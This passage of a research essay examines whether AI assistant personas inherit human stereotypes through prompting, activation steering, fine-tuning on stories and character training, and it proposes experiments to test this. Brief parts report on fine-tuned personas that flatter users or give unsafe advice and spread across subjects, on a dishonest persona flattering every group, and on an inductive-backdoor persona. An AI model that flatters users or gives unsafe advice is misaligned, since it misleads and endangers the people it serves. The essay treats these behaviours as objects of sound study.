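A 100-item personality questionnaire confirmed that the models mostly took on the traits. One exception was Llama's conscientious persona, which scored only 0.008 standard deviations above the default. If Llama's stereotypes stay the same under that persona, that is little evidence about whether changing a persona changes stereotypes, because the personality hardly changed.

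The questionnaire is also relevant to Scott Alexander's argument that asking a model for one trait brings others with it. Feng and colleagues compared the changes in the five traits a prompt didn't target with how traits go together in 25,914 people. When a prompt lowered a trait, the side effects partly resembled the human pattern, with a cosine of about 0.55 in each model. When a prompt raised a trait, other traits still changed, but the resemblance disappeared (−0.29 in GPT-4o mini, 0.00 in DeepSeek and −0.11 in Llama). However, the human data record how people describe themselves, and a model might instead follow stereotypes about kind or honest people.

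### Separating tone from fairness

Feng and colleagues measured bias in three ways. In the first test, a question leaves out the information needed to answer it. For example, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to say which of them was the secretary. The correct answer is that there is not enough information. If $e$ is the share of wrong answers and $s$ is the share of those that fit the stereotype, the bias score is

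$$B=100\,e\,(2s-1)$$

A model scores 20 if it answers 40% of the questions wrongly and three quarters of those errors fit the stereotype. It scores 100 if every answer fits the stereotype.

In the second test, the models continued sentences about people and groups, such as "Jacob Zachar is an American actor whose". A program rated how positive each continuation was on a scale from −1 to 1. The third test was the word-sorting task of Bai and colleagues.

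A cheerful persona will raise the ratings in the second test for everyone, which doesn't make the model fairer. Feng and colleagues therefore also measured the differences between groups. If $\mu_i$ is the average rating for group $i$ and there are $K$ groups, the between-group sentiment gap is the average difference over all pairs:

$$G=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lvert\mu_i-\mu_j\rvert$$

The amplification gap is the change in $G$ when the model takes on a persona:

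$$A=G_{\text{persona}}-G_{\text{default}}$$

Suppose a model's sentences about two groups have average tone scores of 0.30 and 0.10, and a kind persona raises them to 0.60 and 0.40. The gap is still 0.20, so $A$, the change in the gap, is 0. If the second group's average had instead risen to 0.55, the gap would have shrunk to 0.05, and $A$ would be −0.15.

Because $G$ doesn't record which group scores higher, a persona that exactly reversed the gap between two groups would also give $A=0$. Sentiment scores can also miss stereotypes. A model that praised actresses for their charm and actors for their skill could show no gap in sentiment while repeating the stereotypes of warmth and competence that Fiske and colleagues describe.

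### What the personas changed

On the ambiguous questions, no persona consistently reduced bias. By default, GPT-4o mini had bias scores of 0 for gender, race and sexual orientation, but 70.0 for physical appearance and 46.7 for social class. Llama scored 20.0 for gender and 86.7 for physical appearance. The personas left these biases in place or strengthened them, and the low-honesty persona had the largest effect. It raised Llama's scores for physical appearance and social class to 100 and the model's average across all categories to 54.5.

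These scores may rest on few questions. The scores Feng and colleagues discuss are multiples of about 3.3, which would fit 30 questions per category. A model that answered wrongly one time in ten would still get all 30 right about 4% of the time, so a score of 0 does not rule out a modest bias.

In the sentence test, the personas often changed the tone for all groups together. For many traits, both the high and the low version made the text more positive than the default. The gap between groups changed reliably in only a small minority of the 144 combinations of model, persona and subject (gender, race, politics and religion). Feng and colleagues did not adjust for the number of comparisons, so about seven combinations would appear to show a reliable change by chance.

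The largest exception was Llama's gender gap, which widened under low agreeableness. Feng and colleagues report an increase of 0.28, but their full results show a rise from 0.064 to 0.363, or about 0.30. GPT-4o mini's racial gap narrowed by about 0.1 under high agreeableness, high honesty and low openness, while its religious gap widened by a similar amount under several personas.

The table gives the gender gaps for the personas most relevant to kindness and honesty.

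| Persona | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.170 | 0.189 | 0.064 |
| High agreeableness | 0.073 | 0.133 | 0.023 |
| Low agreeableness | 0.131 | 0.195 | 0.363 |
| High honesty | 0.049 | 0.106 | 0.023 |
| Low honesty | 0.047 | 0.129 | 0.095 |

The kind and honest personas had smaller gender gaps than the default in all three models. This is only weak evidence that they made the models fairer, because GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek also had smaller gaps when the persona was dishonest. But the test could also miss a real effect, even if a persona halved a gap the size of GPT-4o mini's default. Each gap compares only 50 sentences about men with 50 about women, and the 95% interval for that default gap runs from 0.041 to 0.300.

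All twelve personas are compared with the same default measurement, so an error in that measurement affects every comparison. GPT-4o mini's racial gap was smaller than the default for 11 of the 12 personas, and its religious gap was larger than the default for all 12, including opposite personas such as honest and dishonest. Either assigning any persona changes these gaps, or the default sample had an unusually large racial gap and an unusually small religious one by chance. Repeating the default run and adding an irrelevant persona, such as a stamp collector, would show which explanation is right.

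The results also depend on the scoring method. When a second language model rated a subset of the texts, its ratings matched the original program's in 75.7% of the combinations on whether a persona made the tone more or less positive, but in only 54.2% on whether the gap widened or narrowed. The finding that personas change tone is therefore much better supported than any individual result about the gap.

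### Does the word-sorting test reach deeper?

By default, the models' average scores on the word-sorting task were at or near the maximum of 1 (0.98 for GPT-4o mini, 1.00 for DeepSeek and 0.93 for Llama). Most scores did not change when the models took on a persona, and the largest change was a fall of 0.43. Feng and colleagues conclude that personas affect a model's output but hardly change the associations beneath it. They argue that scores near the maximum could not rise but had plenty of room to fall.

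The score has less room to fall than it appears, because a forced choice doesn't record how strong a preference is. Suppose a kind persona lowers the probability of "Steve" for the word "command" from 99% to 60%. Feng and colleagues set the model to give its most likely answer every time, so it still chooses "Steve" and its score stays at 1.00.

Feng and colleagues treat word sorting as the deepest of their three tests, but it is still an output, like an answer or a story. They did not examine activations, so their results cannot show that a persona leaves the model's internal structure unchanged. A researcher could test this by recording the activations for "nurse" and "engineer" in the same sentences, with and without a kind persona, and comparing their positions along a gender direction. If the distance between the two jobs stayed the same while the model's tone changed, the persona would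 have left that encoded stereotype intact.

The personas were also only one sentence long. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that longer descriptions, example conversations or further training might affect bias where their prompts did not. They did not test personas with a name, gender or job, which could introduce stereotypes more directly than an abstract trait.

### Evidence that kinder personas help

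In an earlier study, *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reached the more hopeful conclusion that high agreeableness and high honesty help to reduce bias. They gave three models personas based on the same six traits and tested them on 29,246 ambiguous questions from the same collection. The table shows the average bias scores, calculated with the same formula.

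| Persona | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.55 | 1.50 | −0.07 |
| High agreeableness | 0.54 | 1.54 | −0.36 |
| Low agreeableness | 3.39 | 6.41 | 1.85 |
| High honesty | 0.72 | 1.50 | −0.17 |
| Low honesty | 2.49 | 2.72 | −0.39 |

The improvement is clear only in GPT-4o mini. Llama did not improve, and Qwen had almost no average bias to remove.

Even GPT-4o mini's improvement is smaller than it appears from the averages, because biases in opposite directions cancel out. By default, the model scored 8.33 for religion and −6.64 for social class, where it tended to answer against the stereotype. When the signs are ignored, its average bias across the eleven categories was 2.90 by default and 2.18 with high agreeableness. That is a fall of about a quarter, whereas the signed average fell by about two thirds. Its gender score rose slightly with high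 agreeableness, from 1.24 to 1.70.

The two studies disagree more about the default models than about the personas. For questions about physical appearance, GPT-4o mini scored 0.76 in Wang and colleagues' test and 70.0 in Feng and colleagues'. For social class, it leaned against the stereotype in one and strongly toward it in the other. Personas are unlikely to explain these differences, since neither figure involves one. The studies may have used different questions, prompt wording or ways of interpreting the replies. GPT-4's near-perfect answers to such questions in Bai and colleagues' study fit Wang and colleagues' low scores better than Feng and colleagues' high ones.

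The studies do agree that a bad character can make a model more biased. Low agreeableness raised the average score in all three of Wang and colleagues' models, by much more than high agreeableness lowered it in any of them. This may be because chatbots are already agreeable. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), Bhandari, Fay and colleagues could raise Llama 3 8B's agreeableness only from 4.2 to 4.5 on a five-point scale, but could lower it to 1.3. If agreeableness reduces stereotyping, post-training may already have produced most of the benefit. Repeating the experiment on a pretrained model, which starts out less agreeable, would test this.

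Wang and colleagues' results also show why tone is a poor measure of fairness. When GPT-4o mini continued sentences about different groups, 34.5% of its texts were clearly positive by default, compared with 92.0% when its persona was low in honesty. The texts became more positive because the dishonest persona flattered every group, not because it was less prejudiced.

### Stereotypes that persist after prompting

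Asking a model to be kind has only a weak effect, but a prompt that mentions stereotypes might do more. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts aimed at the stereotypes themselves. The model read sentences containing two workers and a pronoun, and was asked which worker the pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, the paper measured how much more often the model chose that worker when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". If a model chose the nurse 30% of the time for "he" and 80% for "she", its bias for nurses would be −50 percentage points.

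They first measured this bias from the probabilities the model gave to each continuation of the sentence, then measured it again with a multiple-choice version of the task. Across occupations, the two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or more in all four models. Results for pretrained models also correlated closely with those for versions trained to follow instructions, at 0.99 for Mistral 7B and 0.98 for Falcon 40B. Jobs that a model associated with women before this training remained associated with women afterward.

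A high correlation shows that the pattern of bias across jobs persists, but the bias may still shrink. If a prompt halved the bias for every job, the correlation would be 1. In Llama 3 70B, the average size of the bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with the multiple-choice prompt, even though the pattern stayed almost the same.

Some prompts changed the bias much more than others. Llama 3 8B had an average bias of 27.8% with the plain multiple-choice prompt. A general instruction to avoid bias lowered it only to 25.8%, and the bias was 28.6% with a method that gave the model a role and asked it to reflect on its answer. But telling the model that most people in the stereotypically female job were men and most people in the stereotypically male job were women lowered the bias to 9.3%. Irrelevant statements such as "all people are alive" had no such effect. A method that first replaced the original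 terms with neutral placeholders lowered the bias to 5.7%, although it barely changed the pattern of bias in Mistral and Falcon.

A prompt that directly contradicts or hides a stereotype can greatly reduce a model's use of it. But the model may still encode the link between nurses and women and rely on the prompt instead. A preliminary analysis by Sivakumar and colleagues is consistent with this, since the model's attention heads, which carry information between words, behaved much the same with and without the prompt. Changing the activity of the few most biased heads partly reduced the bias.

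### Steering one trait can move another

Steering acts directly on a model's activations, so it might seem more likely than a prompt to change the stereotypes beneath the persona. It also makes side effects easier to study, because a researcher can measure how much the directions for two traits overlap.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues computed a direction for each of the Big Five personality traits. The directions for extraversion and openness had a cosine of 0.68, while those for extraversion and conscientiousness were nearly independent (0.04). The directions for agreeableness and neuroticism, the tendency toward anxiety and distress, had a cosine of −0.55, so steering toward agreeableness also steers away from neuroticism.

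When the researchers forced all five directions to be at right angles, the overlap disappeared, but steering became much weaker. They suggest that some pairs of traits share features the model needs to express either trait. In the end, they separated only the pairs that overlapped most. A follow-up, *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026), by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, found that steering one trait still changed others even when the directions were fully separated.

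Other researchers are more optimistic. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, describe trait directions as approximately orthogonal (at right angles) and report that any side effects are predictable. But their direction for "nervous" overlaps with the one for "careless". They attribute this to text that describes anxious people as distracted or clumsy. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) computes the directions one after another, adjusting each for the changes caused by earlier ones, and reports nearly independent control of five traits.

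The amount of overlap also depends on the layer and the training text. In *ORBIT* (2026), the same two attributes were nearly independent in some layers and strongly opposed in others. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* attributes the overlap between warmth and sycophancy partly to examples that were meant to show only one of them but showed both. An overlap can therefore reflect how researchers wrote their examples as well as what the model learned in pretraining.

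### How kindness could bring gender with it

The same kind of overlap could link a personality trait to gender or status. If $\hat t$ is the direction for kindness and $\hat g$ the direction from men to women, both scaled to length 1, then adding $\alpha\hat t$ to the activations changes the gender reading by

$$\Delta_g=\alpha\,(\hat t\cdot\hat g)$$

Suppose the kindness direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the direction from men to women, and the researcher steers toward kindness with a strength of 5. The persona also moves 1.5 units toward women, even though the researcher meant to change only its kindness. If the average man and the average woman are 6 units apart, that is a quarter of the distance between them. If kindness also had a cosine of −0.2 with high status, the same steering would move the persona one unit toward lower status.

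Some findings hint that models make such a link. *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models* (2022) found that two early models, BERT and GPT-2, rated women's names as more agreeable and conscientious than men's, though it tested only 20 names for each gender. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) found that models that interpret images tended to associate positive traits with women and negative ones with men. These results suggest that a kinder persona would lean female. In professional texts, however, Kumar and colleagues found that agreeableness moved the language toward male stereotypes. They also found larger trait effects when the persona was a man. Their experiments used prompts and scored the text's language, so they do not show how steering would change a persona's own gender.

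Removing the overlap before steering might not prevent the change. If a model has learned that kind people are usually women, its later layers could still represent the speaker as female based on kindness alone. A similar process could explain why fully separated trait directions still affected one another. To check, a researcher could remove the gender component from the kindness direction, steer with it in an early layer, and measure the gender reading in every later layer. If the reading started at zero and then moved toward women, that would be evidence that the model derives gender from kindness.

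Studies of trait steering often don't take this measurement. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues checked the steered models' fluency, knowledge and reasoning, but not their gender or status. *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* (Handa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting, further training and steering. The same design would suit a study of gender and status, since all three methods could target the same trait.

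Such a study should measure the persona's own gender separately from its stereotypes about other people, because steering could change the first without changing the second. For example, an Assistant steered toward kindness might start using feminine verb forms for itself in Hindi while still writing the same share of its fictional engineers as men.

The prompts in these tests should not describe a personality. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit descriptions of personality consistently overrode steering. If the prompt already described the Assistant as warm, steering might leave its gender unchanged only because it had left its personality unchanged.

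## Testing what training passes from human characters to the assistant

Prompts and steering alter a persona for one conversation, but the default Assistant comes from training. The most direct way to study what it inherits from human characters is therefore to train a model on text about people and see which of their traits the Assistant picks up. *Story Imprinting*, published in September 2026, describes experiments of this kind. One of them concerns status, and the method would also suit the study of stereotypes, which the experiments were not about.

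### Tracing a habit to its source

The researchers fine-tuned chat models, giving the finished models a short round of further training on thousands of very short stories. In each story, one human asks another for something, usually help. The models learned to reply with these stories when a user requested one.

In one experiment, half of the 8,000 training stories featured a friendly helper who gave good advice. In the other half, the person approached for help was dismissive and tried to end the conversation. Each kind of character also had an odd habit, which the researchers call a tracer. When someone forbade them to do something, the friendly helpers started mentioning bees and the dismissive characters started mentioning crows. Ordinary training gives a chatbot no reason to mention bees when it is forbidden to do something, so if the Assistant does this after training on the stories,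 it must have learned it from the friendly characters.

Bees might be easier to learn than crows, so the researchers also trained models on stories with the habits swapped. If $h_1$ and $r_1$ are the rates at which the Assistant shows the helpful and the rival characters' habits in the first version, and $h_2$ and $r_2$ the rates in the swapped version, the average gap is

$$\frac{(h_1-r_1)+(h_2-r_2)}{2}$$

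Suppose the rates are 60% and 10% when the helpful characters mention bees, and 40% and 20% when they mention crows (invented figures). The differences are 50 and 20 percentage points, and the gap is their average, 35 points. Any advantage that bees have raises the first difference and lowers the second, so it largely cancels out in the average.

A second model tested the trained models by playing a user who wanted advice about a barbecue, bathroom tiles or a new puppy, and who at some point ruled something out. The Assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. It also showed the helpful characters' habit more often than those of four other rivals, but the rates were only about 30% and 20% when the rival was a polite person asking for help.

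The models had learned both habits. When a system prompt told them to be dismissive, they mostly showed the dismissive characters' habit. A pretrained model that had never been trained as a chatbot behaved similarly when example dialogues made it play either a helpful assistant or an irritable friend called Fred. The models had learned from the stories which kind of person has which habit, and each persona showed the habit of the people it resembled. This complicates the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, because a story about someone else is not direct evidence about who the Assistant is.

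In preliminary experiments with stories about AIs, the AI characters' habits did not pass to the Assistant significantly more often than human characters' habits did. If that result holds up, fictional secretaries could influence the Assistant as much as fictional voice assistants like Alexa do.

### Preferences that no character states

Fiction often conveys stereotypes without stating them, as when a novelist shows that a woman would rather comfort a friend than check the accounts. A second experiment tested whether the Assistant picks up preferences shown this way. Every helper in the stories gave competent advice, but some leaned in eagerly when the subject was spreadsheets and stiffened when it was grief or job loss, while others did the reverse. The researchers removed any story in which the narrator named the preference.

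They then asked the Assistant, Kimi K2.6, which of two tasks it would rather do. Before fine-tuning, it chose spreadsheets over emotional support 36% of the time. Fine-tuning on stories with neutral body language raised this to 43%, stories about people who liked spreadsheets raised it to 66%, and stories about people who disliked them lowered it to 16%. The preference also spread to tasks that weren't in the stories. The model trained on stories about people who liked spreadsheets chose logic puzzles over recommending comforting books and films 61% of the time, compared with 32% for the model trained on stories about people who disliked them.

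These pairs of tasks happen to match a gender stereotype, but the researchers did not vary the characters' gender or measure the Assistant's gender. The experiment shows that the Assistant can pick up a preference from human characters when the text only implies that preference. In another experiment, the Assistant also picked up harmful behaviour from characters who were otherwise helpful.

### Changing only the university

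Friendly and dismissive characters differ in everything they say, which makes it hard to know which difference the Assistant responded to. The university experiment avoids this problem. A language model wrote stories in which the helper owned a mug, a sweatshirt or a diploma from a university, with a placeholder for the university's name. The researchers filled in the name only after the story was finished, because a model that knew the helper had gone to MIT might also have made the helper richer or set the story in Boston.

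The names came from two lists of 19 universities. One included Harvard, Stanford, MIT and Oxford, and the other included Wichita State, the University of Northern Iowa and Middle Tennessee State. When the other character said they were confused, helpers from universities on one list began comparing things to otters, and helpers from universities on the other list began comparing things to octopuses. In half of the 7,216 stories, the other character never said they were confused. As before, the researchers made a second version of the stories with the animals swapped, and they trained four copies of GPT-4.1 on each version.

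The Assistant showed the elite characters' habit in 49.6% of conversations and the other characters' habit in 21.7%. The table shows how the gap changed, in percentage points, when the researchers used other animals or less narration.

| Habits | Little narration | Rich narration |
|---|---|---|
| Otters and octopuses | 22 | 28 |
| Dolphins and elephants | 25 | 3 |
| Bees and crows | 14 | 6 |

The elite characters had more influence in all six cases, but the size of the gap varied too much to summarize in one figure. The gap also changed with the training settings. With one learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), Kimi K2.6 showed the elite habit in 44.7% of conversations and the other habit in 13.0%. With a rate five times as high and larger batches of stories, the figures were 26.5% and 23.3%.

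The two lists differ in more than prestige. Every university on the second list is American and public, while most on the first are private and three are European. The elite universities are also far more famous, so a model may connect a habit with "Harvard" more easily than with a university that rarely appears in its training data, regardless of what it associates with either. Large public universities known mainly for their sports teams would make a useful third group, because they are famous without being academically elite.

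### Moral beliefs and a moving baseline

The researchers next tested whether elite characters could also change the Assistant's opinions. In each of 6,000 new stories, one character argued either that protecting future generations should be a top moral priority or that people alive today should come first. In one version, the future-focused characters came from elite universities and the present-focused ones did not. A second version reversed this, and a third assigned the universities at random. The table shows the percentage of the time the models then took the future-focused side when answering open questions and when choosing between two charities.

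| Model and test | Before training | Universities at random | Elite characters future-focused | Elite characters present-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, open questions | 25.2 | 27.5 | 54.8 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4.1, charities | 16.3 | 69.2 | 71.8 | 44.8 |
| Kimi K2.6, open questions | 23.3 | 61.3 | 84.2 | 61.8 |
| Kimi K2.6, charities | 13.1 | 63.4 | 81.8 | 68.5 |

Training changed the models' choices substantially even when the universities were random. GPT-4.1 went from choosing the future-focused charity 16.3% of the time to 69.2%, although the stories argued for both sides equally often. Comparing the trained models only with the original would therefore overstate the effect of the universities, which did not cause most of the change.

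The last two columns give the fairest comparison because those models were trained on the same stories with the names exchanged. The models took the future-focused side 13 to 34 points more often when the elite characters did. If elite characters were simply more influential, the models should also have been more future-focused than the random version when those characters were future-focused, and more present-focused than it when they were present-focused. But with present-focused elite characters, Kimi was no more present-focused than with random universities, and on the charities it was slightly less so.

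This may be because the model already connected the two. Philosophers at Oxford did much to develop the future-focused view, called longtermism, so a Yale graduate who defends it may fit the model's training data better than one who attacks it. That would explain three of the four rows, but not GPT-4.1's choice of charities. A moral question with no such association would be a cleaner test.

### Resemblance, prestige or expertise?

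*Story Imprinting* favours the explanation that the model represents the Assistant as similar to people from elite universities. Lu and colleagues compared the Assistant with other roles using activations, whereas *Story Imprinting* infers similarity from what the Assistant learns from each character. Nobody trained the Assistant to identify with a university, so the similarity might come from something else it shares with these people. The Assistant knows a lot about technical subjects, and the model may expect the same of someone with an MIT mug, even though all the helpers in the stories give equally good advice.

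The model might instead defer to prestige. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against this. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on documents asserting false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, and varied whether the people and institutions in the documents were real and respected, invented, or absent. This made no clear difference to how firmly the model adopted the claims.

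However, all the documents about a claim agreed, so the model never had to choose between sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models do favour credible sources when texts in a prompt conflict. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), false claims attributed to credible sources also swayed models far more often than the user's own belief did. Those experiments involved no training, but the university stories also present two rival positions.

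Deference is therefore a plausible explanation for the moral beliefs. It explains the otters less well, because nobody in the stories claims anything about otters that a model could believe on authority. For deference to explain the otters, the model would have to copy high-status people's mannerisms as well as their opinions. The researchers do mention preliminary evidence suggesting that a character's social status affects how much the Assistant adopts from that character.

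A system prompt telling the trained model to play a helpful graduate of Wichita State could help separate resemblance from deference. If the model follows characters who resemble the one it is playing, it should switch to the non-elite habit, just as the dismissive persona switched to the dismissive habit. If it defers to elite people, it should keep the elite habit whoever it is playing. A researcher could also separate expertise from prestige by changing the words on the mug to the name of an electricians' union, which suggests expertise without much social status, or a yacht club, which suggests the opposite.

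Whichever explanation is right, the elite characters in the stories were not stereotyped. They behaved like the others, apart from the animals. The risk comes from ordinary text, which may portray graduates of famous universities as arrogant or well connected as well as clever. If the Assistant learns more from such characters, it could pick up those traits too.

How much this happens in real training is uncertain. Each story mentions the university about five times, which the researchers call very unnatural, and real training data mixes stories with many other kinds of text. Simple habits still transferred when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary chat data. But in the pretrained model, habits transferred much more weakly when the stories were part of a mixture resembling pretraining text.

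### The same test for gender, ethnicity and class

A version for gender would give female helpers one habit and male helpers another, then swap the habits. If the Assistant picked up the female helpers' habit more often across several pairs of habits, that would be evidence that the model represents the Assistant as more similar to female helpers than to male ones. Nobody seems to have published such a test for gender, ethnicity or class.

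A character's gender is harder to isolate than their university because it appears throughout a story. The writer would need placeholders for names and pronouns, with separate ones for "him" and "his", since English uses "her" for both. Changing the helper's gender also changes the relationship, for example from a man helping a man to a woman helping a man, so the person asking for help should be male and female equally often.

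First names also suggest age, ethnicity and class, so a list that pairs Emily with Jamal would vary at least gender and ethnicity at once. The researcher should use many names and match the two lists for popularity, generation and ethnicity. The existing stories are unsuitable, even though their characters have names, because the model that wrote them may have described characters with women's names differently from those with men's names.

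Even if the stories differ only in the helper's gender, the model might interpret the same advice as kinder when it comes from a woman. The Assistant might then adopt her habit because its own character resembles that of kind people. The researcher could check this by asking the model to rate each helper's warmth and competence before training it on the stories. If the women scored higher on warmth, a second set of stories could make the men slightly warmer until the ratings matched. If the Assistant then adopted the men's and women's habits equally often, the earlier gap would be due to warmth rather than gender.

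As in the projection test, the researcher could repeat the experiment with random groups of names, each half female, to see how large a gap arises by chance. Since the university gap ranged from 3 to 28 points, a single gender gap of five points would mean little.

To test for ethnicity, the surname on the helper's office door could vary while the first name and pronouns stayed the same. But surnames can also suggest class and recent immigration, so each group would need a range of them. Class is the easiest of the three to test. A photograph on the helper's desk could show their parents outside a law firm or a laundromat. If every helper had the same job and education, a preference for the lawyers' children would be hard to attribute to expertise. Such a preference would also help explain the university result.

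A gap would show which characters the Assistant learns from, not that it already behaves like a woman or a lawyer's child. To test whether a stereotype passes to the Assistant this way, the researcher would replace the otters with a stereotyped trait, such as apologising unnecessarily, and give it only to the female helpers. If it does, the Assistant should apologise unnecessarily more often than it would after training on stories in which only the male helpers do so.

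### Did the nineteenth century bring its prejudices?

A model can inherit a whole outlook from a character, not just one trait. The best-known example is the nineteenth-century persona that Betley and colleagues produced by training a model on archaic bird names, in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). A model that adopts this persona might also adopt the period's views about women, servants and empire.

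*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual description of the result, which is that the model believes it is in the nineteenth century. This description does not settle the question, because a model can believe that, and count 38 American states, while still thinking that women should vote.

Work on other historical models suggests that a model can imitate a period's style without adopting its prejudices. *TimeCapsule* (2026) argues that models which imitate nineteenth-century prose readily keep modern ethical and political assumptions. It contrasts them with a model that was confined to the language of the period and preserved historical prejudices about empire and gender. *Chronologic* (2026) found that recent models exaggerate how the past differed from the present. For example, when they write as if from the nineteenth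 century, their female characters may be far too pious.

A bird-trained model that made sexist remarks might have absorbed the period's views, or it might be producing a modern caricature of them. To test this, a researcher could ask it about women's work and education without mentioning a date, and compare its answers with those of three other models: one trained on modern bird names, one instructed to play a Victorian, and one trained only on texts of the time. If its answers differed from those of the model trained on modern bird names, and were closer to those of the model trained on period texts than to those of the model playing a Victorian, it would probably have absorbed some of the period's views and not just a caricature.

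### How character training works

Developers also change the Assistant's character on purpose. Companies publish little about their methods, so Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built an open version in *Open Character Training*. They gave three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) eleven characters, including a sarcastic, a mathematical and a loving one.

The researchers first wrote a "constitution" for each character, a list of about ten statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model then answered questions with the constitution in its prompt, while the small model answered the same questions without it. Training made the small model more likely to give answers like the larger model's and less likely to give answers like its own original ones.

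In the last stage, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on itself, including Wikipedia-style biographies, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues then trained it on this text to teach it details of the character that the constitution had left out.

This last stage could bring in a stereotype that nobody wrote down. If a model associates love with mothers, a loving Assistant might describe itself in motherly terms, and training on those descriptions would make the association part of its default character. Maiya and colleagues released the training text, so a researcher could compare how often such descriptions appear in the loving model's reflections and in the mathematical model's.

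Maiya and colleagues measured the change in character by offering a model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and telling it to adopt one in its answer without naming it. A second model guessed the choice from the answer. From 25,000 such choices, they ranked about 150 traits with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players by their results. Before training, the three models' rankings correlated at 0.44 on average. After training on the loving constitution, the correlation was 0.87, so three quite different Assistants had become similar. Adding words such as "motherly" or "deferential" to the list of traits would test whether the models had also come to share a stereotype.

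The new characters were also hard to remove. In one test, the original model gave the first answer in a conversation and the trained model continued it. A classifier then tried to identify the trained character from the continuation. For Llama, its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.95 after all the training stages and 0.79 when the self-written text was left out. A stereotype learned from that text might therefore persist even when a user tells the model to stop playing a character.

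Finally, Maiya and colleagues ran five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning on three of the characters. They report little change except in a deliberately malicious one, but their figures include some larger shifts. The loving version of Qwen fell from 54.7% to 47.4% on a test of truthfulness and rose from 59.5% to 70.0% on a test of common sense. Training a model to be loving can evidently change its results on tests that have little to do with love, but these tests do not measure stereotypes.

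### Stereotype tests before and after training

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) comes closest to a before-and-after test. It trained models on eleven data mixtures to change their values, then gave them three tests of social bias. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) follows bias through training with a similar set of tests. Neither paper studies character training like that of Maiya and colleagues.

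Both use CrowS-Pairs, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence expresses a stereotype and the other contradicts it. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model finds the stereotyped sentence more probable. Longer sentences are automatically less probable, so *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* divides the logarithm of each probability by the sentence's length in bytes. A pair counts as stereotyped if

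$$\frac{\log P(x_{\text{stereo}})}{\text{bytes}(x_{\text{stereo}})}>\frac{\log P(x_{\text{anti}})}{\text{bytes}(x_{\text{anti}})}$$

A score of 50% means no overall preference. Because the test needs only probabilities, it works on pretrained models as well as chatbots, so it is convenient for tracking one model through every stage of training.

But it measures what the model predicts about other people, not what the Assistant is like. Maiya and colleagues released models that would allow tests of both. A researcher could compare the fictional workers that the original, loving, sarcastic and mathematical versions of Llama generate, then compare how these versions describe themselves and how readily they defer to users.

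### How far a trained trait spreads

Such a test also has to cover more than one subject, because a trait learned in one may not appear in another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured this for two personas, one that gives unsafe advice and one that flatters users. They trained five models on a single subject, such as medicine, and counted how often the persona appeared in that subject and in others, such as home repairs.

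The two rates followed a simple rule. Let $\Phi^{-1}$ be the function that converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Then

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

where $p_{\text{trained}}$ is the rate in the trained subject, $p_{\text{other}}$ the rate in the other one, and the slope $\beta$ shows how strongly the second rises with the first. For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted models of different sizes from different developers. Standard ways of restraining training, such as penalising large changes, mostly moved a model along the line, so the persona spread less only because the model had learned it less well.

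Training only part of the network did change the slope for unsafe advice. Between medicine and home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of subjects.

A lower slope reduces the persona's spread to other subjects only if the model has learned the persona well. Suppose $\alpha$ is −1 and the slope is either 0.8 or 0.4 (invented figures). If the persona appears in 98% of answers in the trained subject, it appears in about 73% of answers elsewhere with a slope of 0.8 and 42% with a slope of 0.4. If it appears in only 16% of answers in the trained subject, the lower slope produces more spread, with the persona appearing in about 8% of answers elsewhere, compared with 4% for the higher slope.

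By contrast, flattery appeared about as often in new subjects as in the trained one, whichever layers the researchers trained. Deference, which people stereotypically expect of secretaries, is closer to flattery than to unsafe advice. If deference spreads the same way, an Assistant that learned to defer in customer service would defer just as much when giving medical or legal advice, and restricting training to the last layers would not prevent this.

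Mukherjee and colleagues followed one trait across several subjects, but their method could also test Scott Alexander's argument that training one trait brings in others. A researcher could train models to varying degrees of warmth and plot how often each one was warm against how often it described itself as a woman. If the points from different models fell on one rising line, warmth training would increase femininity by a predictable amount. A flat line would count against Alexander's argument.
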